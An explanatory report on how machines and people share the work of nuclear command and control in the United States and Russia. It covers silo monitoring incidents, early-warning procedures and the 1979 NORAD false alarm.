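# Automated but Not Automatic: Machines and People in Nuclear Command and Control

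## What nuclear command systems do, and what separates automated from automatic

Nuclear command and control consists of the people, procedures, sensors, computers and communications through which leaders direct nuclear forces and prevent their unauthorized use. Satellites and radars watch for missiles, and officers in command posts assess the sensor data. Orders travel by radio and cable to crews in launch control centers, submarines and bombers, who act on them. American writers usually add "communications" to the name and abbreviate it to NC3. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) gives an estimate of 250 separate American systems on the ground, in the air and in space, which must keep working during and after an attack on the country.

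Nobody designed these systems as a whole. *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) traces the American network to 1955, when the United States and Canada began a line of 57 Arctic radar stations to look for Soviet bombers. Separate services then added to it for decades. *Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (Larsen, 2019) calls the Air Force's share of the network a "spaghetti bowl of systems", although the Air Force had a sound reason for buying each one at the time.

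In the United States, only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons. In Russia, the order comes from the president as supreme commander. Most of the public evidence concerns these two countries, and it is uneven. American officials publish handbooks and testify to Congress but keep the details classified. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a 2001 book, is one of the fuller open accounts of the Russian system. It says that there is "almost no information" about Russian command and that it relies on a few unclassified publications, above all a 1995 study by the American analyst Bruce Blair, so the word "probably" in the chapter marks real uncertainty.

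### Two demands that pull apart

A nuclear command system must launch weapons when the person entitled to order a launch gives a valid order, even if an attack has already wrecked much of the network. It must also prevent any launch without such an order, including one caused by an accident, a theft, a faulty sensor or an officer acting alone. Specialists call this the always/never dilemma. The political scientist Scott Sagan credits the phrase to Peter Feaver. Sagan writes that political leaders asked American military commands "to do the impossible", in a passage quoted in the blog post *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*.

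Many measures that serve one demand weaken the other. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, sort them into positive controls, which ensure that an authorized launch happens, and negative controls, which prevent any other launch. Storing warheads apart from their missiles is a negative control. It gives a thief or a rogue crew far more to do, but it also slows a loyal crew that has a valid order and little time. Codes that only national leaders hold stop a crew from launching on its own, but they also leave the weapons useless if the leaders die before sending the codes.

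A government can fix that weakness by giving lower-level commanders the authority to use the weapons. In *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, Arceneaux (2023) argues that doing this early in a crisis raises the chance of nuclear use, even if neither side formally crosses the other's red lines. The steps that keep forces always ready also remove barriers against unwanted use.

Warning systems involve a similar trade-off. A false positive, a report of an attack that isn't happening, could start a needless war, while a false negative, a failure to detect a real attack, could leave a country unable to retaliate. With the same sensors, making the alarm harder to trigger reduces false positives but increases false negatives.

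Machines can serve as negative or positive controls. Saltini and colleagues list mechanical and electrical locks among the negative controls and a "fully automated launch system" among the positive ones. Whether automation makes nuclear weapons safer therefore depends on which step the machine performs.

### The chain from status report to launch

Larsen summarises nuclear command as "understanding the situation, deciding what to do, and then doing it". The Pentagon officially lists five functions: situation monitoring, planning, decision-making, force direction (sending and ending orders) and force management (training, deploying and maintaining the forces). Much of the planning and force management happens long before a crisis. Dividing the chain into six steps shows more clearly who or what acts at each moment. The table gives the typical division of labour, mainly from the American account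 by Saltini and colleagues, with Russian details from *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*.

| Step | What machines typically do | What people typically do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Monitor the forces | Track the readiness of weapons continuously and report it without anyone having to ask | Read the reports, respond to faults, raise or lower readiness |
| 2. Detect an attack | Sense the heat of rocket launches, track objects by radar, raise an alert when the data cross a preset threshold | Set the thresholds beforehand, watch the incoming data |
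| 3. Assess the report | Combine data from different sensors; compute paths, likely impact areas and time to impact | Judge whether the attack is real and how large it is, then inform the leaders |
| 4. Decide | Display options and their likely consequences | The president or supreme commander, with advisers, chooses whether to launch and how |
| 5. Send the order | Compose a coded message with proof of its origin, relay it over many channels | Authorize the message and release it from a command post |
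| 6. Carry it out | Block arming or launch without the right codes, run the firing sequence | Crew members check the order and act on it together |

The first step runs continuously, while the other five can happen in quick succession. Cortino and Murphy expect the lines between the official functions to blur in a crisis, as leaders and operators work under time pressure and reconcile conflicting inputs. People may still be assessing an attack when the president joins the call.

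Saltini and colleagues state that the machines in the American system process information, suggest options and carry out decisions, but do not decide to launch. They acknowledge that much of the system is secret and that they inferred some functions from open sources. Their statement agrees with what American commanders have told Congress, but no outsider can inspect the equipment to confirm it.

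### Automated and automatic

In this report, a process is automated if machines do most of the work but a person must still act before the consequential next step. It is automatic if that step follows once set conditions are met, without further human action.

Russian engineers distinguish between *avtomatizirovannyy* (automated) and *avtomaticheskiy* (automatic). *GOST 34.003-90* (1990), a Soviet state standard for information-systems vocabulary, defines an automated process as one that people and automation equipment carry out together, and an automatic process as one that runs without human participation. It counts the staff as part of an automated system. *Teoriya upravleniya* (Control Theory), a dictionary from the Russian Academy of Sciences (Agaev, Aleskerov and colleagues, 2024), keeps the distinction. It defines automated control as keeping a person in the control loop for some functions,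 such as setting goals, supervising, or doing whatever is hard to automate, while automatic control has no person in the loop.

The distinction matters because Russian military command equipment is usually labelled "automated", and translators can lose the difference. Soviet forces began to develop "automated control systems" in the 1950s, in parallel with the missile programme, according to Riddle's *Artificial intelligence in the Russian army*. Sergey Karakayev, the head of Russia's missile forces, described a fourth generation of control systems in an interview with the newspaper *Izvestia*. DefenceTalk's *Strategic Missile Forces Upgrade Command and Control Systems* translated his term into English as "automated". Altair's *Nowy system dowodzenia RWSN* (2011), a Polish report on what appears to be the same equipment, used the Polish word for "automatic", which could easily lead a reader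 to conclude that Russia had put a computer in control of its missiles.

By the dictionary's definition, a system is still automated if its human operators merely supervise it, and supervision might mean only a power to interrupt that nobody uses in time. Even a correct label therefore doesn't show how much control people exercise. A more exact test, applied one step at a time, is whether the next consequential step needs a fresh human act. A step is consequential if it brings weapons closer to use or would be hard to take back. An act is fresh if a person performs it after the events that call for it.

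The test also defines "human in the loop" precisely, as an arrangement in which a process cannot continue until a person acts. Cortino and Murphy use the phrase more broadly, for the premise that humans are the morally responsible decision-makers on lethal force. The narrower definition leaves out responsibility and wisdom, but an engineer or inspector could in principle check whether a system meets it by finding where the process halts and seeing what restarts it.

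Three simple cases show how the test works. In the first, a sensor in a missile silo registers a fault and an alarm lights up at the launch control center, the protected post from which a crew watches over the missiles. This kind of monitoring is automated rather than automatic, because nothing consequential happens until someone reads the alarm and sends a repair team or takes the missile out of service. The alarm itself is automatic only in the narrow sense that nobody has to press a button to light it.

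The Russian system, as *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* reconstructs it, mixes the two kinds of process. When satellites detect a group of rocket launches, a warning appears on an officer's screen, and duty officers would probably have to confirm the "missile attack" signal before it went further. Above a certain number of indications, however, the equipment might automatically pass the signal straight to the top of the command system without confirmation. Even then, the missiles would not launch unless people acted. Officers assess the signal, and the supreme commander has to issue a preliminary command, which readies the network to pass on a launch order, and then the launch order itself.

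The Soviet designers also built the system so that the supreme commander could not send a launch order until it had registered a "missile attack" signal, probably to guard against a mistaken decision. A machine's output can thus be necessary for a launch without being sufficient. The test does not measure automation bias, in which an officer or president accepts a warning because the computer produced it instead of weighing it.

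In the last case, a computer is programmed to transmit the launch order if sensors record nuclear explosions on national territory and no message arrives from the leadership within a set time. This system is automatic because no person acts between the explosions and the order. Engineers call equipment that treats silence as evidence of attack "fail-deadly", whereas ordinary safety devices shut down when they lose contact. Soviet designers considered an automatic launch rule for Perimeter, their reserve system for transmitting launch orders, but by all indications never deployed it in that form.

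### Deciding beforehand and deciding at the time

People choose the conditions for an automatic launch, install them and switch the system on, so a human being does make a decision, and this matters for responsibility. But a leader who activates such a rule has decided only that a launch should follow if certain things happen, not whether to launch on the day, when sensors report that they are happening. Someone deciding on the day can look at facts that the person setting the conditions had to guess at, such as which country seems to be attacking, how large the attack is, whether the sensors have been malfunctioning, and whether the other side has just called to say that it was an accident.

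Leaders who decide beforehand can take advice and think for weeks, which they cannot do with missiles in the air, and a rule written calmly may be better than a choice made in panic. But the rule's quality depends on how well its author anticipated the ways its conditions could be met by mistake.

In pre-delegation, a leader gives subordinates permission in advance to use nuclear weapons in certain circumstances, as President Eisenhower did in the 1950s. A chapter in *Understanding Cyber Conflict* describes it as authorizing action "without knowing exactly when and how it will be used", something leaders would much prefer not to do. Pre-delegation can look automatic because the leader decides in advance, as with the computer rule, but it is not, because an officer must still choose to use the permission.

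*The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* describes three conditions for a Russian strike after the leadership has fallen silent. The equipment must confirm that contact with the supreme commander is lost, detectors must record nuclear explosions on Russian territory, and the supreme commander must have given permission earlier, most probably at the same time as the preliminary command. If all three conditions hold, the central or a reserve command post can launch with its own codes. The procedure is automated but not automatic, because the few people at that post must still decide whether to launch.

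A setting that looks purely technical can also be a decision made in advance. American warning systems raise an alert when sensor data cross a threshold and, according to Saltini and colleagues, only when at least two independent sensor systems have detected the threat. The engineers and officers who chose those rules decided long ago how much evidence it takes to call a general to the telephone.

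### How much time there is to judge

The time available for a fresh decision depends heavily on when a country plans to fire back. Launch on warning means launching after detecting an attack but before its warheads arrive, while retaliation after ride-out means launching only after they have exploded.

Launch on warning leaves little time. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2020) puts the flight of a long-range missile from Russia to the United States at around 30 minutes, and that of a missile from a submarine near the coast at perhaps half as long. Steps two to six of the chain must all happen in that time. After allowing for detection, assessment and the mechanics of launching, outside analysts estimate that the president would have less than 10 minutes to absorb the information, review the options and choose. No president has ever had to test that estimate. For Russian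 leaders facing a surprise attack, *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* gives "only a few minutes". Michael Hayden, a former director of the CIA, has said the American system is "designed for speed and decisiveness", and not for debating the decision.

The United States accepts such a deadline because it wants to be able to respond before an attack destroys most of its nuclear forces, their command system and even the president (Winnefeld, 2019, *A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear Decision*). Winnefeld, a retired admiral, nevertheless thinks the arrangement "fraught and risky" and wants presidents to have a delayed response option. Other critics, whom the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) summarizes, argue that the time pressure could lead to an accidental launch. Researchers at the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) point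 out that a president can always decline to strike and continue to gather information, but that in some circumstances waiting may leave the country in a graver position.

Retaliating only after riding out an attack removes the most frightening error, which is launching because a satellite mistook something harmless for a missile. Leaders would be responding to actual explosions, and they would no longer have to decide before the warheads arrive. Those who survive with working communications might deliberate for hours or days. They could use the time to establish who attacked and whether the attack was deliberate, which an explosion alone does not show.

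Waiting out an attack assumes that leaders will survive to deliberate and that links will survive to carry their orders. A country that plans to wait therefore needs command posts, radio relays and weapons that can outlast an attack, and it must decide beforehand who may give the order if the president is dead. Launch on warning keeps the decision with the national leader but makes that leader rely on data that machines provide within a few minutes. Riding out the attack allows more time and better evidence, but the person deciding may be an officer in a bunker acting under a permission signed earlier.

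## Remote monitoring of launchers and command posts

Anyone who orders a nuclear launch, whether minutes after a warning or days after an attack, needs to know which missiles still work. Machines supply most of that information, which they collect around the clock in peacetime. The American land-based force is the clearest example, because nobody is posted at its missile silos. Sensors monitor each missile and its surroundings, and two officers in an underground post miles away respond to whatever the sensors detect.

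### One crew and ten silos

The United States has one type of land-based intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), the Minuteman III, which has been in service for more than 50 years. The Air Force operates it from F.E. Warren in Wyoming, Malmstrom in Montana and Minot in North Dakota. Each base has a missile wing with 15 launch control centers and 150 launch facilities, according to Air Force Global Strike Command's *Air Force to restructure nuclear and missile operations (13N) career field*. A launch facility consists of a silo and the equipment rooms around it.

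According to the U.S. Air Force's *Missile Accident Investigation Board Report* on a 2008 fire, the wing at Warren has three squadrons of five flights each, and each flight has one launch control center and ten silos. Across the three bases, that makes 45 centers and 450 silos. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Sentinel ICBM Restructure to Bring 'More Capability Faster,' Top Commanders Say* reports that about 400 of the silos hold missiles on alert and the rest are spares.

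Distance is the main reason for monitoring the silos remotely. Warren's silos are spread across 9,600 square miles in three states, and the one that burned in 2008 is about 42 miles from the base. A wing would need several hundred people, most of them with nothing to do, to keep even one technician at every silo day and night.

Instead, buried copper cables connect the silos to the launch control centers. Information travels over them in two ways. The centers regularly send electronic queries to each missile to check its health and status, and a silo's own equipment sends an alarm when a sensor detects something abnormal. The reports cover four main subjects:

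- the missile's readiness, meaning whether it could launch if ordered;
- faults in the missile's supporting equipment, such as its suspension system or the heating of the launch tube;
- the power supply, including any switch from commercial power to batteries;
- security, with separate alarms for an outer and an inner zone around the silo.

The crew reads all this at a console that the Air Force installed in the mid-1990s. The network has no outside connection, so an intruder would have to dig to reach it, according to an Associated Press article in Newsday. This isolation also makes maintenance laborious. To test a missile, workers must dig up the cables and splice them to separate that missile from the rest, and decades of tests have left hundreds of splices.

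### A fault, from the sensor to the repair team

The accident report on the 2008 fire gives an unusually complete public record of one fault. On 23 May, the crew of Warren's Alpha flight took over its launch control center at 11 a.m. Forecasters expected thunderstorms, and crews prepare for these by reviewing the procedures for power failures. That afternoon the storms interrupted power at several of the flight's silos, including A06.

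| Stage | What happened at A06 | Does the process wait for a person? |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Commercial power failed, the silo switched itself to batteries, and sensors registered the change | No |
| Status message | At 4:34 p.m. the silo sent five coded alarms to the launch control center; a sixth, for the missile's suspension system, followed at 4:38 | No |
| Crew display | The crew received the codes. The first five normally accompany a power failure and clear when the power returns | Yes: nothing more happens until someone reads them |
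| Crew check | By 10:41 p.m. only the alarms for launch tube temperature and suspension remained. The crew reported them to the maintenance operations center | Yes |
| Choice of response | Under its procedures, the maintenance center can tell the crew to try clearing a fault remotely, tell it to keep watching, or send a team | Yes |
| Inspection | On 28 May a maintenance team entered the equipment room to deal with the suspension alarm and found the walls covered in soot | Yes |

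Inside the silo, a loose connection had caused a battery charger to overcharge the batteries. They gave off hydrogen, which built up because a new cooling system no longer brought fresh air into the room. A spark or flame from the charger then ignited the gas. The fire destroyed a shotgun in its storage case and spread along duct tape to cables inside the launch tube. It hurt nobody and did about $1 million of damage.

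Both remaining alarms were accurate. A circuit breaker had tripped and stopped the launch tube's heater fan, and the fire had burned through wires that monitored the suspension. But the alarms indicated only symptoms of the fire. During a thunderstorm, with power also failing at other silos, the codes looked much like those of an ordinary power failure. U.S. Air Force investigators found that the crew had prepared well enough to respond appropriately.

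Nobody entered A06 for five days after the alarms. Maintenance staff give priority to faults that would prevent a launch, and the missile in A06 was still on strategic alert, the Air Force's term for being ready to launch when directed. That may explain the delay, although the investigators do not give it as the reason.

In an emergency, the crew follows a different checklist, recording what is happening and notifying its superiors and the emergency services, including security forces if someone may have broken in.

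### Fifty missiles out of contact

The arrangement depends on the messages getting through. On 23 October 2010, an entire squadron of fifty missiles at Warren, the same squadron that had suffered the fire, dropped out of contact. Those missiles made up a ninth of the land-based force at the time. A lieutenant called a remote command center at nearly two in the morning to report that the crews had no idea what was happening, according to VICE News' *The Plan to Make America's Nukes Great Again Could Go Horribly Wrong*.

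A squadron's five launch control centers share a communications network, and each has its own time slot for querying the missiles. That night one center began transmitting in the wrong slot, and its signals collided with those of the others. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the spokesman for Air Force Global Strike Command compared the result to 50 people talking at once on the same walkie-talkie frequency. The crews could no longer get usable answers, even though the cables were intact and the power was on, contrary to early press reports of a power failure.

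The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon cites hardware glitch in ICBM outage* (2010) reports that the crews' consoles showed error messages and "launch facility down" warnings. The crews could not tell whether the missiles were in good order. They also lost the silos' intrusion alarms, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Out of Control* (2010), so they could not rule out a break-in.

The crews needed about 45 minutes to find the faulty center and isolate it. They then switched control of all 50 missiles to one of the other centers, and soon every center except the faulty one was back in the network. *No Significant Threat From Missile Communication Glitch, Officials Say* (Cronk, 2010) reports that security forces with television cameras went to each of the 50 sites to confirm that nobody had tampered with the missiles, and that the inspections took several hours.

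The outage occurred because someone had replaced a circuit card in a computer and left it an eighth of an inch short of fully seated in its slot. Investigators wrote that the scenario "sounded very familiar", because the same fault had occurred in 1998, according to Associated Press' *Margin for error 1/8 of an inch in nuclear world*. Experts had then advised technicians to lay a straightedge across the cards after replacing one, to check that they all sat at the same height. The Air Force never put some of the 1998 recommendations into practice. The investigators thought the straightedge might have prevented the outage.

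Having five centers protects a squadron against the loss of one or two, but it gave no protection against a center that kept transmitting at the wrong time, because all five depended on the same network and timing. Engineers call this a common-mode failure, in which one fault disables the main equipment and its backups together.

Pentagon officials told reporters that the missiles could not have launched by accident during the outage and that backup systems could have fired them if necessary. One of those backups is an airborne launch control center, an aircraft whose crew can launch the missiles by radio. The officers on duty left the backups switched off that night because the country was not on a high state of alert. A post by the Federation of American Scientists, *Nonsense about New START and ICBMs*, argued that the outage made no difference to national security, since the missiles carried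 only about 3 percent of the country's warheads.

John Noonan, a former missile officer at Warren, disagreed and told a panel that the outage was "a big deal", Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. In 300 shifts he had lost contact with a single missile perhaps three or four times, but in this outage one circuit board had cut off 50 at once.

Both were discussing whether the United States could still have retaliated. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman officer whose work on Russian command the previous section drew on, was worried about an unauthorized launch instead. He wrote in Time's *Could Terrorists Launch America's Nuclear Missiles?* that the crews could no longer detect and cancel an unauthorized attempt. VICE News later made the same point.

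Blair described his own scenario as remote, and the missiles would still have rejected any launch order without valid unlock codes. Officials insisted that other safety and security systems worked throughout. The chance of an unauthorized launch may therefore have stayed extremely small even though one of the safeguards against it had stopped working. Even so, the outage did more harm to the "never" side of the always/never dilemma than to the "always" side, because a backup aircraft could still fire the missiles, while the crews on the ground had lost part of their ability to prevent a launch.

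### Fewer centers for the next missile

The Air Force plans to replace the Minuteman III and its supporting infrastructure with a system called Sentinel. It plans to have 24 launch centers, down from 45 today, and a command center for each of the three wings. If the number of silos stays at 450, each launch center's crew will be responsible for about 19 silos on average instead of ten.

New fiber-optic cables make this possible. They carry far more data than the old copper lines and may allow the Air Force to halve the number of launch control centers, according to Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 29 No. 8*. The new network will need roughly 5,000 miles of fiber across five states. *Missile Alert Facilities And Sentinel Launch Facilities*, from an enthusiasts' website, adds that the Air Force intends to demolish all 45 existing field posts and put a communications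 building at each location, with about eight launch centers per wing.

Crews of two officers will continue "around-the-clock alert", according to the Air Force Nuclear Weapons Center's *LGM-35A Sentinel* (2026), but much more will depend on software. Sentinel will connect the people who operate, maintain and guard the missiles far more closely, which could speed up repairs but also gives attackers more to target. Minuteman crews update targeting codes by a manual, mechanical process, and the system's age protects it from most hackers. Colonel Charles Clegg, then Sentinel's program manager, told the Associated Press that the new network would also be closed, with extra security at its boundary and inside it.

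Nobody can test that promise yet, because the software is unfinished. In February 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, found that the Air Force and its contractor had not settled the software's design and were replanning its delivery, according to Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2026). A separate GAO snapshot lists silo design among the unfinished work.

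The larger number of silos per center also makes a failure like the one in 2010 more serious. How serious it would be depends on how easily another center could take over. In 2010 a single Minuteman center took control of all 50 of its squadron's missiles, so a crew can handle more than ten, at least for a while.

The schedule has slipped repeatedly. The Air Force originally wanted Sentinel in service by 2029. In early 2024 its costs rose so far that the law required a Pentagon review, and the program has been in restructuring since. In its February 2026 plan, the U.S. Air Force's *Delivering deterrence*, the service set three targets:

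- approval to resume full development, known as Milestone B, by the end of 2026;
- a first test launch in 2027;
- an initial operational capability in the early 2030s.

In September 2026 the Sentinel program was still awaiting approval and new cost figures were not ready, according to Aviation Week's *USAF Sentinel Design Matures And Tests Continue Ahead Of Key Decision*. *Sentinel ICBM achieves vertical stacking ahead of 2027 initial flight testing* (Stassis, 2026) reported that the program stacked a complete but inert missile upright that month and kept its 2027 date for the first flight. GAO expects that flight later, in March 2028 (The Washington Times, 2026).

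Construction has barely begun. The Air Force had hoped to reuse the Minuteman silos but decided in 2025 to dig 450 new ones. *Air Force May Buy Land for 120 New Sentinel ICBM Silos* (Hadley, 2026) reports that the service may have to buy land for as many as 120 of them and that it opened a supplementary environmental review in October 2026. Kirtland Air Force Base announced plans for a pilot cable project of just over 23 miles in two Nebraska counties in the summer of 2026. Some Minuteman missiles will probably serve into the 2050s, so crews may be reading status reports from the old copper network for another 25 years.

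### Russia's numbered generations

Russia faces a harder monitoring problem because many of its land-based missiles are mobile. Silos can communicate by cable, but a Yars missile, the main modern type, can be carried on a large truck that crews drive out of its garrison and hide in the countryside, so reports and orders must often go by radio or satellite.

The central command post of the Strategic Rocket Forces, the service that operates these missiles, is at the top of the network. It is in a bunker 30 meters underground at Vlasikha, near Moscow. Ryabikhin (2019), in *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems*, writes that it is in constant communication with all the force's combat posts, where almost 6,000 officers are on duty. The "automated combat control system", which the Defense Ministry describes in numbered generations, links them.

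The fourth-generation combat management system came in with the Yars. The ministry said in 2015 that the system would make orders more likely to get through and carry them farther, so that mobile launchers could patrol more widely, according to Interfax's *RVSN introduces fourth generation combat management system* (2015). RVSN is the Russian abbreviation for the Strategic Rocket Forces.

The ministry promised four main improvements from the fifth generation. Orders would travel in digital form. Reports would come back over jam-resistant wire, radio and satellite channels, so a unit could still report if it lost one. Commanders could monitor the state of the missiles continuously and assign new targets remotely and quickly. Ryabikhin adds that the new retargeting works only with modern missiles, such as the Topol-M, Yars and Bulava, and not with the older R-36 and UR-100.

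With remote retargeting, the monitoring network also carries target data. Errors and intrusions on it are therefore more dangerous, because they can change what a missile will do, whereas those on a link that only brings back status reports can at most mislead a commander.

The ministry also said that both the fourth and fifth generations of the system could send orders directly to the launchers, bypassing the command posts in between (Interfax, *RVSN to begin switching to automated combat control system in 2016*, 2016). Sending orders directly does not by itself remove the crew, and the statement does not specify what people at the launcher must still do.

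Each generation is probably a moderate upgrade rather than a new system, with new radios, computers and software added to equipment that stays in place. The Rocket Forces reportedly deployed the third generation in 2008. In December 2011 they announced that the fourth would follow in 2012, and by 2016 they were preparing to install parts of the fifth. Countries do not usually replace the whole command network of their nuclear missiles every four years. The ministry's claims about the fourth and fifth generations also overlap, which supports this interpretation.

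The system's present state is uncertain. An earlier ministry statement, carried by TASS, gave 2016 as the starting date for the fifth generation. Industry was still testing it in March 2016, and three years later Ryabikhin could say only that its first elements had been due after 2016. These statements do not establish how many units have it today or whether it works as promised. They are also announcements by the ministry that owns the system, whereas the American record includes alarm codes, times and the Air Force's own findings about what went wrong.

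### Errors that people can correct, given time

Machines are well suited to monitoring, which is continuous and consists mostly of repeating the same checks and getting the same results. A sensor can do this for a thousand hours without fatigue, but people are bad at such work. An officer who watched ten sets of gauges through the night would soon stop noticing them.

The other reason is that most mistakes are easy to correct. If an alarm is false, a maintenance team makes an unnecessary trip. If a fault goes unnoticed, the next inspection may find it, as happened at A06. Above all, people can check what the machine reports by going to the silo and looking. Noonan's three or four lost contacts in 300 shifts suggest that small failures are routine, and crews have procedures for them.

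A costlier error occurred in May 2014, when a Minuteman at Warren failed during a diagnostic test and technicians trying to find the problem caused about $1.8 million of damage to the missile, according to Air Force Global Strike Command (2016). The accident injured nobody, and its effects stayed inside one silo because the monitoring system does not launch missiles in response to bad readings.

However, status data influence people who make larger decisions. Admiral Richard Correll, who heads U.S. Strategic Command and oversees American nuclear forces, said in early 2026 that he gives "very close attention" to how many missiles are available each day, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. A commander has to start from such a count when advising the president on options, so if the count is wrong, the options are wrong too, even if everyone in the chain behaves sensibly.

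The two incidents at Warren show that the count can mislead in either direction. In 2008 a missile was listed as ready while its equipment room burned. It may well have been able to launch, since investigators found the conductors in its main cable undamaged, but nobody could have known that from the alarms. In 2010 the consoles listed 50 missiles as down, though the Pentagon said an aircraft could still have fired them.

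Both errors occurred in peacetime and did not affect any decision about nuclear war. During a crisis, a sudden loss of contact with 50 missiles could look like sabotage or the start of an attack. A leader who believed that the force was disappearing might feel pressed to use what remained. The remedy would again be to send people to look, which took several hours in 2010. A president deciding whether to launch on warning would not have that much time.

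## How early warning is automated and how people judge its reports

Early warning relies on satellites, radars and command posts to detect and assess an attack. Nobody can go and look at a missile in flight, as a crew can when it doubts an alarm from a silo, so early warning depends on checking one instrument against another. In both the United States and Russia, machines find and count the missiles, and officers then judge whether to believe the result.

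### The American chain

Strategic Instruction 534-16, a 111-page manual that U.S. Strategic Command issued in 2011, gives an unusually detailed view of American procedure. The Nautilus Institute, a research group, obtained a redacted copy under freedom of information law. Hayes (2026) summarizes the manual in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 “Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations”*. He cautions that a newer manual may have replaced it, but he thinks the main features of the design still apply.

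The manual divides warning into detection, discrimination and notification. Detection means picking out a launch from background noise such as the aurora or the glare of the sun. Discrimination means using the missile's location and direction to work out whether it threatens the United States or its allies. Notification means sending the result to the command centers. According to the manual, the potential for mistaken reports "can never be eliminated", however engineers set the system's sensitivity.

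A warning of a Russian attack would pass through roughly these steps:

1. Satellites sense the heat of the rocket motors shortly after launch. Computers compare it with the heat signatures of earlier launches, and a ground station at Buckley, in Colorado, turns the data into reports.
2. Radars in Alaska, Massachusetts, California, Greenland and England track the missiles themselves. They pick up missiles from submarines within minutes and long-range missiles from Russian territory several minutes later.
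3. Computers match the reports with one another. The network sends each report over several routes in case one fails, so the computers also delete the copies.
4. Officers at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian warning command, work out what kind of attack it appears to be. Their commander judges whether North America is under attack.
5. The main command posts confer by telephone and bring in more senior people if the threat persists.

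*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), describes three levels of conference call. Duty officers hold a missile display conference. A threat assessment conference adds senior commanders, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and a missile attack conference adds the president. As of October 1980, nobody had convened a missile attack conference.

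Only some of these steps require a person. The manual allows notification to pass from computer to computer, so a warning can reach the command posts automatically. Assessment is automated but not automatic, because a commander has to say whether the attack is real. If the responsible command cannot give an assessment, the head of Strategic Command gives it. The manual also requires a separate assessment of every nuclear explosion, even after a commander has confirmed earlier ones.

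The human checks vary in strictness. The United States runs a second warning network for its forces overseas, where short-range missiles may arrive within a few minutes. Commanders there have accepted more false reports in exchange for faster warning. In peacetime, an operator on this network must take two separate actions to release a report, such as pressing a button twice. This protects against a slip of the finger but not an error of judgment, since the same person takes both actions. In a crisis or war, the site's commander may drop the second action. The overseas network is formally separate from the one that warns the president, but the two share satellites and a ground station, and Hayes worries that a fault could affect both.

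Even the part of the system built for speed relies on people talking to each other in set phrases. After the first report, staff at the Missile Warning Center join a call with the overseas commands, sort real data from false and read out a summary. They then poll the listeners. If one doesn't answer, the caller says "Nothing Heard" and moves on.

Hayes objects that the manual repeatedly requires "unambiguous" information, which he thinks real sensors can seldom supply. Hart and Goldwater's count supports him. They found 78 conferences in 1979 about detections that might have threatened North America, and another 69 in the first half of 1980. The command posts held about 3,700 routine conferences over the same eighteen months. Detections have increased since then. Crews at Buckley now see between six and 20 missiles on a quiet shift, according to Hayes, and a regional war can produce hundreds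 in a day.

### The Russian "missile attack" signal

The Russian "missile attack" signal informs the leadership, and a launch order cannot be sent without it. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* describes the equipment that carried the signal, some of which Russia has since replaced.

The signal goes from the early-warning system's command center to the central command posts of the air defense forces and the General Staff. Officers there would probably have to confirm a signal based on satellite data alone, unless it contained enough indications of an attack to go directly to the top leadership. No public source gives that threshold. The exception makes some sense, since a large attack leaves less time to respond and stray glints of light are unlikely to be mistaken for a hundred launches. But a computer fault can produce a false report of two thousand missiles as easily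 as one of two, as NORAD discovered in 1980.

After the signal is transmitted automatically, duty officers still check its credibility against all their other information, including satellite images. The most senior officers receive a report on Krokus terminals, which display the scale of the possible attack and the areas where the warheads would probably land. In a surprise attack, the signal would also switch on Kazbek, the communications system that connects the president, the defense minister and the chief of the General Staff.

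Radars normally have to confirm what the satellites have detected before the equipment will accept a launch order. The satellites do not cover every place a missile could come from, so radars can also generate the signal alone, but they then have to track the targets somewhat longer and meet somewhat stricter criteria. The preliminary command can come earlier if a crisis has already put the forces on high alert.

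The lock makes a first strike harder, because there would be no enemy attack to detect. Staff at the General Staff's central command post would have to generate the signal by hand, and both the president and the defense minister would have to order them to do so. A president could therefore start a nuclear war only with the defense minister's cooperation. The lock does not protect against a false alarm, because a false signal opens it just as a true one does.

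### November 1979: a simulated attack on live screens

On 9 November 1979, the displays at NORAD's headquarters inside Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado, showed a mass Soviet attack, and the system automatically sent the same warning to other command centers. Newspapers reported that someone had caused the false alarm by loading the wrong training tape, but the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls that a distortion. NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulation somehow reached the live display. NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the exact failure.

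The officers could tell little from the pattern on their screens about whether the attack was real. According to Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, the pattern matched an all-out attack on command centers, bombers and land-based missiles, as one would expect of a simulation meant for testing. The officers had to look at the sensors themselves to discover that the attack was simulated.

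*NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979), a set of White House and Pentagon memos, gives the official version. Harold Brown, the defense secretary, told President Carter that officers at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, noticed contradictions within a minute. NORAD's display showed more than 200 missiles launched from submarines, but the radars and satellites were working and had detected none. A threat assessment conference declared the warning false in less than six minutes. In the meantime, ten fighters had taken off, along with the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war, without him on board.

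Accounts of the response contradict each other. Brown assured Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated and that no nuclear forces had gone to a higher state of alert. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015) states that missile crews went on the highest alert and that bomber crews boarded their planes. According to a National Security Archive headline, NORAD concluded eight minutes after the warning that an "attack was underway", which is hard to reconcile with Brown's figure of six minutes. Brown had access to the records, but he was defending a system he was responsible for.

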